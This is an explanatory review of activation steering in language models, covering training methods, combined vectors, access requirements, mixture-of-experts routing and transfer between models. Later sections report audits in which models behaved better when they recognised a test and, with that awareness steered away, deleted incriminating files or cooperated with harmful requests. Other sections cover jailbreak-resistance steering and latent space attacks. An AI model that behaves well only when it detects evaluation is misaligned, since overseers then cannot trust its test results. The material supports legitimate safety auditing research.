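Another option is to train a steering intervention and the weights together and keep both in the finished model. According to *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), steering and weight updates can express different functions. A layer takes an activation x and outputs x + F(x). Fine-tuning the layer can change F but leaves the x term unchanged. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, so it changes x and F(x) in the same way.

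Suppose the ideal output is 2x + F(x), and each method can only multiply by a constant. Fine-tuning can produce x + bF(x), where the coefficient of x is always 1. Steering can produce a(x + F(x)), where x and F(x) always have the same coefficient. Combining them with a = 2 and b = ½ gives 2x + F(x), which neither could produce alone. This kind of steering is more flexible than adding a constant vector.

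The paper reports that joint training also exceeded the best results of either method alone on real datasets. This is some of the clearest evidence that the two methods can contribute different things. However, joint training requires training both the weights and the intervention, so it loses much of the compute that steering saves.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

A model never encounters steered activations in ordinary training, which may be one reason that strong steering damages its answers. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, address this with a method called KL-then-steer. Before steering Llama 2 7B Chat, they trained it to give nearly the same answers to ordinary questions with or without a vector:

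1. Build a vector by contrasting sentences about a concept such as crime or anger with sentences about a harmless one such as tennis.
2. Add it to the model at a random strength, positive or negative, while the model processes ordinary questions.
3. Adjust the model's weights, using LoRA, to bring the steered outputs closer to the original model's unsteered outputs.

The training minimizes the average of:

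KL( p_θ(· | x, v) ‖ p₀(· | x) )

Here x is an ordinary question, v is the random vector, p_θ gives the steered model's probabilities for the next token and p₀ gives the original model's. Some training steps use no vector, so that the model also keeps its abilities when the developer isn't steering it.

Stickland and colleagues found that this training didn't teach the model to ignore steering altogether, though in principle it could have. The training questions were ordinary, and steering still strongly affected the model's responses to jailbreak prompts, which look very different.

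After this training, Stickland and colleagues steered the model towards refusing harmful requests. The success rate of jailbreaks fell by 44% relative to the original model, while the MT-Bench score fell by only 1.5%. The original success rate for this kind of jailbreak was around 20%, so the reduction would bring it to about 11%. They were not aiming for a rate near zero. The training also helped on a different task. With a vector against sycophancy at a given strength, the trained model chose the user's suggested answers less often and was more accurate.

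They suggest steering only the prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious. Their simple classifier worked poorly in the early layers, so they used layer 20, the first where it classified more than 60% of the MT-Bench prompts as safe. Such a classifier could still flag many harmless prompts, so the side effects of steering matter even if the developer intends to steer only harmful ones.

KL-then-steer first trains the model so that steering does less damage, then steers it to give fewer harmful answers. Several vectors can share the same training run. But Stickland and colleagues found that training the model with DPO, on the same harmlessness data they used for their vector, made it more robust without reducing its general abilities. Steering's main advantage in this setting is that a developer can apply it to only some requests, or change it without retraining.

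*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains only a replacement for the MLP at the steered layer. The replacement must let steering change the target behaviour without changing other behaviour, and must work like the original MLP when there is no steering. A developer then fits steering vectors to the modified model. For vectors that target corrigibility, the success rate of harmful requests from datasets outside the training data fell from 42.5% to 14.4% on Gemma 3 4B, and from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma 3 12B. The problem that KL-then-steer addressed in 2024 therefore also occurs in newer models, and a small amount of training can greatly reduce it.

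### Steering as an input to reinforcement learning

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses steering to build a reward model from at most 130 examples. An ordinary model reads examples of good and bad answers along with the correct verdicts. The method records the average output of each attention head at the last token, then searches for the heads most useful for judging answers.

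To score a new answer r to a prompt p, the program inserts the recorded averages at those heads and asks the model whether the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the probability that the model replies "Yes":

s(r | p) = P("Yes" | p, r, the question, the inserted activations)

The model's weights don't change, and the prompt doesn't have to include the examples. The next table compares this method with asking the same model to judge the answers directly, with or without eight examples in the prompt. It gives the percentage of correct preferences on RewardBench, which contains pairs of better and worse answers.

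| Model | No examples | Eight examples in the prompt | Activation reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 57.9% | 50.7% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |

The activation reward model clearly improves on a small model's unaided judgement. But OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6% without steering, so a developer who can use a stronger model as the judge may get better rewards that way. On a benchmark that also includes images, the steered LLaVA model scored 53.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

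A reward model also has to withstand reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit mistakes in the reward. The paper introduces a reward hacking benchmark, PreferenceHack, in which the wrong answer is longer, more neatly formatted or more positive in tone than the right one. Activation reward models reportedly beat GPT-4o on it. However, they first received 80 examples of the type of bias in each test, so the result shows that they can adapt to a known bias. During reinforcement learning, a model may find biases that nobody thought to include in the examples.

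The paper proposes using these scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but accuracy on fixed pairs is only indirect evidence that this would work. Reinforcement learning trains the language model towards answers with high scores, including those that the reward model scores too highly. Even a good activation reward model would remove only the need for labels and for training a separate reward model, and the language model would still have to generate all the answers.

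Steering can also influence which answers the model generates. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) samples several attempts at each problem, leaving some unsteered and adding a different vector during each of the others. It then scores the attempts and uses the scores to update both the model's weights and the vectors. The attempts should differ more than repeated samples from an unsteered model, which makes it more likely that one succeeds.

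This targets the first of the critic's two openings, the good answers that reinforcement learning fails to find. If it works, steering makes reinforcement learning more effective rather than adding a separate gain. A benefit is plausible for both uses, but the benchmark results on rewards don't show that a model trained with those rewards would behave better.

### Several vectors at once

A developer who wants a model to be honest, polite and cautious might add a vector for each. With two vectors at the same layer, the steering equation becomes:

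h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

If two steering vectors v₁ and v₂ each have length 1 and are added with strengths α₁ and α₂, the total push along v₁ is α₁ + α₂(v₁·v₂). Suppose both strengths are 4 and the dot product is −0.5. The push along each direction is then 4 − 2 = 2, so each vector cancels half of the other's effect. With a dot product of 0.5, the push is 6, which might be strong enough to degrade the model's answers.

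Vectors at right angles avoid this problem, but the total change still grows as more are added. Four such vectors at strength 4 move the activation by 8 units. A developer can average the vectors to limit the change, but this reduces each one to a quarter of its strength. Adding vectors can also produce an effect unrelated to those of the individual vectors, as it did with Hewitt's two vectors.

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) found that steering vectors for individual behaviours worked, but that merging them into one vector mostly failed. With the merged vector, only myopia still changed substantially in the intended direction. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier study tried eight ways of merging, including sums and averages, and that some made the model produce degenerate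 text.

Van der Weij and colleagues got better results by adding each vector at a different layer. This reliably changed both myopia and wealth-seeking, but its effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were smaller and less reliable. They suggest that vectors at separate layers interfere with one another less.

Trained vectors may be easier to combine. According to Wicaksana and colleagues, adding two vectors in the BiPO experiments could preserve both behaviours and even strengthen them, but the experiments tested only pairs.

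SYNC, a method proposed by Wicaksana and colleagues, chooses a layer for each vector at every token. It compares the recent activations at each layer with each vector and assigns the vector to the layer that seems most receptive to it. The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B steered towards four undesirable traits at once with difference-in-means vectors. Each number is the average rise in the trait's score per unit of steering strength. The experiment also used negative strengths, which should suppress the traits.

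| Trait | Averaged vector | A fixed layer for each vector | SYNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 0.026 | 0.216 | 0.365 |
| Seeking wealth | −0.001 | 0.039 | 0.188 |
| Resisting correction | 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.203 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.144 |

The averaged vector had almost no effect. Wicaksana and colleagues attribute this to interference between the traits, but averaging also cuts each vector to a quarter of its strength, which may be part of the cause. Across two models, seven traits and two ways of computing the vectors, SYNC had the largest effect in 21 of 28 cases, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant in 15. It failed in some of the others. On Mistral 7B, for example, the sycophancy vector had a slightly negative effect under SYNC, compared with an effect of 0.299 when each vector had a fixed layer.

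SYNC adds the averaged vector to the user's prompt at every layer before the model starts its answer, then chooses a new layer for each token of the answer. When Wicaksana and colleagues tested the two parts separately, steering the prompt produced most of the improvement. Choosing the layer significantly improved the main measure for only one of four combinations of model and vector type, so it contributed less than the method's description suggests. A merged vector can therefore still be useful, depending on where and how strongly the developer applies it.

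Vectors merged at a single layer often conflict, and applying them at separate layers reduces the conflict but doesn't reliably remove it. The main SYNC comparison doesn't test each vector on its own, so it doesn't measure how much of each vector's effect remains when they are combined. It also combined at most four traits, far fewer than the 50 behaviours in the earlier cost comparison with RLHF. Until someone shows that dozens of vectors can work together, the low cost of a single vector isn't a good basis for estimating the cost of replacing broad training with steering.

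## What access each method needs

Steering, fine-tuning and RLHF all act on the inside of a model, but they need different things from it. The labels white-box and black-box hide this, and the label in between, grey-box, has no agreed meaning:

- In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), it means that the user also sees the probability of an output.
- In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it describes a company that deploys someone else's model and can read the logs and system prompts, but doesn't have the weights.
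- In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes reading some activations and fine-tuning on custom data.

A developer with grey-box access could compute a steering vector under the third definition but not under the first two. The third definition builds on *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which is about what auditors need rather than about steering.

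### Seven permissions

A list of separate permissions is clearer:

1. **Reading outputs**: sending text and seeing the answer.
2. **Reading output probabilities**: seeing how likely the model thinks each possible next token is.
3. **Reading activations**: recording h at a chosen layer and token.
4. **Writing activations**: replacing h with h′ before the next layer runs.
5. **Computing gradients**: running the backward pass.
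6. **Holding the weights**: having the model file.
7. **Knowing the architecture**: knowing how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect.

Someone who has the weights and a large enough machine can get the other six kinds of access. But a company could let outsiders read and write activations on its own servers without giving them the weights.

The table shows what each method requires of whoever carries it out, who need not be the person who wants the change.

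| Method | Outputs | Output probabilities | Read activations | Write activations | Gradients | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Decoding methods | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Difference in means | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Optimised vector | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
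| LoRA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | In practice | Yes |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training a sparse autoencoder requires reading the model's activations, but adding a published feature at a fixed strength only requires modifying them. Steering with an optimised vector requires reading activations only if the vector's strength depends on them.

LoRA is listed under weights because people normally use it with access to them. At rank 1, its update adds (a·x)b to a layer's output, so someone who could read the layer's inputs, write to its outputs and compute gradients could train and run a LoRA without the model file. LoRA therefore needs little more access than an optimised vector with a varying strength.

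Decoding methods change the model's scores for the next token without changing its activations. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes several of them. One adds the difference between the scores of two smaller models, one trained to show the behaviour and the other to avoid it. The paper's own method replaces such helper models with a table of token scores computed from labelled texts. If a service returned the probability of every possible next token, a user could adjust the probabilities, pick a token, append it to the text and send the result back, with a separate request for each token generated.

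### Why the architecture matters

A steering vector must have as many numbers as the activations it changes, which is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B and 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B with vectors that had an average length (norm) of 4,664, usually added at a strength of 4. Dividing such a vector by its length but keeping the strength at 4 would make the push more than 4,000 times smaller.

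The developer also has to know where in the model's code to attach the vector. Most methods attach it to the residual stream, but Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads, so a developer using their method has to know how many heads each layer has and where the heads' outputs appear.

The best layer to steer is hard to guess even within one model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors that affect whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. In Gemma 3 12B, three of these vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, yet the layers selected for them ranged from 12 to 41. Ostermann and colleagues recommend that developers document which architectures and layers support steering, which would save others some of the work of finding a layer.

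### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts. *MASCing* (2026) explains that a small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. Some models also have shared experts that run for every token.

The router chooses an expert using the same activations that steering changes. In the politeness example, h = (1, 2, 1) and v = (2, 0, 1). If the router scores expert A by the second number and expert B by the first, then without steering A scores 2 and B scores 1, so the router chooses A. With α = 1, h′ is (3, 2, 2), so B scores 3 to A's 2 and the router chooses B. Steering for politeness has also sent the token to a different expert, which may be worse at the task.

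*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ordinary steering methods on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. The average success rate was 9.5%, but it rose to 51.8% when the steered model was made to use the experts it would have chosen without steering.

Their solution is to remove the part of the vector that the router responds to:

v′ = v − QQᵀv

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the rows of the router's matrix. Adding v′ leaves every expert's score unchanged at that layer. In the example, v′ is (0, 0, 1), which loses most of the original vector. In a real model the loss can be much smaller, because a router with 8 experts responds to at most 8 of several thousand dimensions.

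Steering at one layer can still alter routing in later layers. To prevent this, the method compares the steered activations with those of an unsteered run and removes any difference that would affect the later routers. This requires running the model a second time.

Keeping the original experts makes sense if routing depends more on a request's subject than on how the model answers it. Zhang and colleagues found evidence that it does. Routing changed little when they altered coding or translation requests so that the model would decline them, but it differed much more between coding and translation requests.

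Across six mixture-of-experts models, the final method raised average accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 41.0% to 58.6%, and success at replacing facts on the CounterFact benchmark from 16.8% to 96.3%. The method also doesn't compute the vector as a difference in means, so the Mixtral test better isolates the effect of routing.

The method needs the router's matrix, which is part of the weights, so being able to read and write these models' activations may not be enough unless the company running the model does the projection. Other methods steer the router directly. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) raises the scores of experts associated with English or Chinese to change how a model handles other languages. This requires write access to the router scores, which an interface for adding vectors to the residual stream might not provide.

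### Why a vector belongs to one set of weights

The order of the numbers in an activation is arbitrary. Suppose someone swaps the first two numbers throughout the three-number model from the politeness example and rearranges the weights to match. The output vector for "sorry" changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1), and the one for "whatever" changes from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 1). The model gives the same answers as before. But the old steering vector, (2, 0, 1), now adds 3 to the score of "whatever" and only 1 to the score of "sorry", so it makes the replies ruder.

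There is no reason to expect two models trained separately from random starting weights to arrange their internal representations in the same way. A fine-tuned model starts with the arrangement of the model it came from, so a steering vector made for the original model may still work. Rimsky and colleagues found that vectors from a base model kept much of their effect in the chat version.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested this more systematically. It used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics, one per layer, then swapped them between versions of the same model. The table shows how much the swapped vectors improved the receiving model, as a percentage of the improvement from its own vectors.

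| Receiving model | Vectors from the base version | From the instruct version | From the mathematics version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 100% | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 94% | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 36% | 21% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 100% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 55% | 100% | −34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 100% | 28% | – |
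| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 74% | 100% | – |

Only 4 of the 14 swaps kept more than half of the improvement, and one made the model worse, so the paper's conclusion that further training largely preserves the useful directions is stronger than these results support. However, in the case closest to an ordinary update, vectors from the base version kept 55% to 94% of their effect in the instruct version. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) also cites evidence that BiPO vectors transfer between models in the same family, especially for concepts such as power-seeking.

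Steering stored in the weights also survives further training better in some models than in others. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, a weight edit that amplified a direction for brevity cut the average answer length across five models from 108 tokens to 61. After supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the three Llama models kept the whole reduction, Qwen3-14B kept 29% of it, and SOLAR-10.7B's answers returned to their original length. After RLHF on different data, all five models kept at least 95% of the reduction.

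Moving a vector between models of different widths requires a translation. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran two models on the same text and fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Multiplying a steering vector by P converts it for use in the other model. The tests used vectors that make Gemma 2 2B and 9B answer in another language. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own vector, and for others it had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well.

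*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) builds its map from the models' output vectors, which turn activations into word scores. This map let vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models steer the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly with effects similar to those in the original models. Both papers transferred vectors between related models, so they are weak evidence that a vector from one company's model would work in another's.

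Transferring vectors between models also does little to reduce the access a developer needs. Chen and colleagues had to read activations from both models to fit their map, and the other method needs part of both models' weights. Either way, the developer still has to write the translated vector into the second model.

### Steering on a customer's behalf

Fine-tuning and RLHF also need white-box access, but a customer can fine-tune a closed model by uploading examples to its provider. The provider holds the weights, computes the gradients and runs the tuned model, while the customer sees only outputs.

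A provider could offer steering in the same way:

- **From examples.** The customer uploads contrasting examples. The provider computes the vector, searches for a layer and gives the customer a setting for the strength.
- **From a list of features.** The provider publishes labelled sparse autoencoder features, and the customer chooses one and sets its strength.
- **From a vector.** The customer uploads the numbers, and the provider adds them at the requested layer.

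With the first two, the customer needs only to read outputs, as with prompting. The provider can also recompute the vector when it updates the model, and can protect the routing in a mixture-of-experts model without revealing how it works. Uploading a vector is more flexible, but the customer has to know the architecture and have a way to get the vector. Most customers would find uploading useful only if the provider also let them read activations.

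A provider could support steering vectors with little technical difficulty, since Xu and colleagues' tool already adds steering to vLLM. Safety is a more serious objection, because even a vector meant for something harmless can weaken refusals. A provider can check uploaded fine-tuning examples for suspicious content, but it can't tell what a list of 4,096 numbers will do without running the model. It would have to test each vector and limit its strength. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a provider that sells fine-tuning already faces a similar problem.

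### Whether prompts can reach the same states

If a prompt could produce the same internal state as a steering vector, people with only black-box access would lose nothing by being unable to steer. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under certain assumptions, no prompt can do this exactly. For a steered prompt s and any other prompt s′, they consider the squared distance between the two activations:

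g(Θ) = ‖F(s′; Θ) − (F(s; Θ) + αv)‖²

F gives the activation that the model computes at the chosen layer, and Θ stands for all the model's weights. The argument has three steps:

1. With common kinds of MLP, g is a very smooth function of the weights. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing on it.
2. Some weights make g greater than zero, so it isn't zero everywhere. A model with random starting weights therefore has probability zero of an exact match.
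3. There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero. Earlier work suggests that training doesn't change this.

Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to difference-in-means vectors. They also show that a vector built to force a match at one token almost certainly fails to match at the next.

But an exact match is a very strict requirement. By the same argument, no prompt could reproduce an activation after a random shift of one millionth of a unit, though this would hardly ever change the model's answer. The proof therefore doesn't show that steering can produce behaviour that prompts can't. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers.

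The experiments give a better sense of how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce. On three models with at most about a billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, looking for one that produced the recorded activation. This recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token for steered ones, which were far from anything a token could produce. The closest tokens usually formed the original prompt, to which the model gave its ordinary answer. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original. Other searches, including trained prefixes, also failed, but no search can cover every prompt. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get.

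*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that searches for text that, when added to a prompt, brings the activations close to their steered values. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the text reproduced the steered behaviour almost perfectly and also worked on other prompts and models. This result is compatible with the proof because different activations can lead to the same answer. How well text reproduces steering depends on the concept, and German is an easy case because a user could simply ask the model to answer in German.

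Text can also produce part of the effect of some trained vectors. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that a vector at the last layer improved performance in mathematics mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with words such as "To" or "Step". Starting the answer with such a word recovered much of the vector's gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but less in Llama 3.1 8B.

People with black-box access therefore can't set the exact internal states, but they can often still get the behaviour by prompting. They give up some control, because a prompt has no adjustable strength and, as Bao and colleagues found, is easier to override than steering.

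## Who can steer, and whether they need to

In late 2026, the companies that build the strongest language models can both steer and train them. Most of their customers can only send text and read the answers. People who run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have full access to them, but these models are somewhat weaker. Outside evaluators get whatever access a developer agrees to or a regulator demands.

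### Developers

Large AI companies seem to make little use of steering to control their products. Goedecke argues in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* that they don't need to, because they can train the model instead. Anthropic steered Golden Gate Claude to keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge, but that model was a demonstration rather than a normal product.

The best-documented use of steering is in the audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. These audits must account for evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A prompt saying that the situation is real could make the model more likely to treat it as a test, and retraining the model to treat it as real would change the model being audited. Steering can weaken the model's representation of being in a test without changing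 its weights.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on that model's abilities and safety, describes how this worked:

1. Collect directions related to testing. Some were sparse autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others came from subtracting activations on contrasting sentences, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.
2. Subtract one direction from the activations while the model responds to scenarios that give it an opportunity to misbehave.
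3. Count how often the model mentions that it might be in a test, and how often it takes a misaligned action, such as deleting evidence.

The table gives the results for three sets of scenarios. The last column shows how often the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved without steering.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned |
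|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. It also took the results as a sign that the model was fairly well aligned, since even under the most effective steering it misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version from the same training run was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

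Anthropic also subtracted ten random autoencoder features to check that the misbehaviour didn't come from disturbing the model in general. None caused a misaligned action in the 100 invented scenarios. But Anthropic matched the length of the random features only to that of the other autoencoder features, so they are a less exact control for the vectors made from contrasting sentences.

The vectors could also have combined test awareness with good behaviour, so that subtracting a vector weakened both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely because the contrasting sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without visible reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have either made the model take every available action or impaired its reasoning.

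Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer with vectors from contrasting prompts. It scaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation at the middle layer, then subtracted them at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that didn't produce garbled or otherwise odd answers. The controls were vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

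In Anthropic's automated audits, another model invents scenarios and questions the model under test. One vector, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, had a clear effect in these audits: the steered model mentioned tests less often and cooperated more with harmful instructions. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour rose above the unsteered rate of Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In separate tests of blackmail, sabotage, deception and sycophancy, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector.

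Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in the audits. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than ordinary tests suggest. Or it might recognise misuse partly by asking whether a situation is a test, in which case it would also ask this in real conversations, and steering would have removed a useful defence. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be very difficult to test which explanation is right.

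Steering didn't remove all of Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for unstated awareness using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated statements about being in a test, but the oracle still detected awareness in a fairly high share of answers.

Anthropic's counting method could explain part of this. It examined 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as aware if any of them suggested awareness. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of tokens, independently, the method would count about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of answers from a completely unaware model as aware. The fall in the rate is therefore more informative than the rate that remained.

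A better check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently under evaluation. Researchers can steer such a model and compare its behaviour with what they trained it to do outside tests.

Evaluation awareness has become more of a problem since these audits. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that most of the evaluator models come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

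### Turning activations into text

Developers can also read activations to find out why a model behaves as it does. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models, both starting as copies of the model they are studying. The first, V, turns an activation h into a short text, and the second, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average of:

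‖h − R(V(h))‖²

For R to rebuild an activation accurately, V has to put as much information about it as possible into words. In the finished systems, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents the readable output as an advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose results trained researchers still have to interpret.

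The method helped trace a fault during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in another language, such as Russian. The texts produced from the activations mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

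Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. An engineer might have found the same examples by checking the data for mismatched languages, but the team knew what to look for from reading the model's activations. They could not have done that with access only to the model's answers.

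The two networks can also produce steering vectors. A researcher edits the text for an activation, has R rebuild activations from both versions, and subtracts:

v = R(edited text) − R(original text)

In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, and the text showed that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text's references to rabbits into references to mice, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. They ran the test to check that the text described something that influenced the answer, and they don't claim that this method steers better than others.

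The method also detected unstated evaluation awareness in the model. By the any-of-50-tokens rule, measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's outputs contained no mention of a test. The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both about designing evaluations. In a further experiment, steering towards evaluation awareness raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and steering away from it lowered the rate.

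But the texts often contain false details. One might name a king from the dynasty the passage is about, although the passage never mentions him. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than specific claims, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also confirm important findings by other methods. On the blackmail test, their method detected less awareness than the model openly stated, because most of the 50 randomly chosen tokens fell outside the relevant passage.

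### Users of open-weight models

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can steer it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and trained networks for several popular open models, so these users can also try the method from the Opus audit.

Users who switch to an open model so they can steer it lose some of the ability of the best closed models, so the switch makes sense only if steering is worth more to them than the lost ability. Goedecke writes that until very recently, no open model was strong enough to be worth steering.

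For many tasks, a weaker model is good enough. Goedecke became interested in steering again because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model, could compete with the cheaper closed models at programming and still run locally. The programmer antirez had just released DwarfStar 4, a program that runs only this model and has steering built in. At the time, its only steering example was a vector that made answers longer or shorter, which a user could also do by asking the model. Goedecke suggests that users of popular open models might eventually share libraries of ready-made features.

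Open access also lets users weaken a model's safeguards.

These users can train their models too, so steering saves them the most when their machine can run the model but not train it. Steering also lets them apply a vector only when they need it. According to Goedecke, Antirez argues that permanently changing the weights can do more damage to a model's abilities than steering.

### Customers of closed models

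Goedecke points out that people who use a model through an API can't access the activations they would need to steer it. For example, only OpenAI can find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5.

Customers have had more access to training. OpenAI has let them upload examples for supervised fine-tuning and has offered reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies a grader, a program that scores each answer, and OpenAI changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest grader checks whether an answer matches a reference. Customers can therefore use a form of reinforcement learning without access to the weights.

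OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified its fine-tuning customers of the change on 7 May 2026. New users can no longer join. An email that a customer posted under the title *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives active customers until 6 January 2027 to start training jobs. Their tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

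In the forum thread *Reinforcement Fine Tuning using gpt-4.1-mini*, a user reports that OpenAI already offered reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, and a reply says that this model is due to shut down as well. Microsoft (2026) also offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini through Azure in April, but that was before OpenAI's announcement.

New OpenAI customers can no longer train the company's models, and they can't steer them either. For them, it makes no difference that steering needs white-box access, which is often described as its disadvantage compared with training. Existing customers can still train until January but can't steer. Both groups can also write a better prompt or switch to a model with open weights.

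### Outside evaluators

Evaluators often want to know what a model might do rather than change how it behaves for users. Casper and colleagues argue that an evaluator with only black-box access can find failures but can't rule out others, because a model has too many possible inputs to test. They also warn that a developer who knows the test questions could change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

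Their example is an audit for political sycophancy, where a model changes its answers to suit a user's views. With black-box access, an auditor can compare answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict the user's stated view from them. If no classifier could do this, the model would be unlikely to tailor its answers to the user's politics. But a successful classifier wouldn't show that the model is sycophantic, since a model can represent a user's politics without changing its answer.

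Casper and colleagues also recommend latent space attacks, a form of steering in which an evaluator searches for changes to a model's activations that make it fail. Activations vary continuously, unlike text tokens, so the evaluator can use gradients to search for harmful changes directly. Some failures are easier to find this way because a change to the activations can act on a concept without the evaluator having to find words that trigger it.

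A failure produced by steering doesn't prove that a user could cause it, since there may be no prompt that produces the same activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a related argument for black-box audits: their results reflect how the system behaves in practice, their methods work regardless of a model's internal design, and they carry fewer risks for the developer. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when an auditor needs more. Evaluation awareness is probably one such case, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it does in practice.

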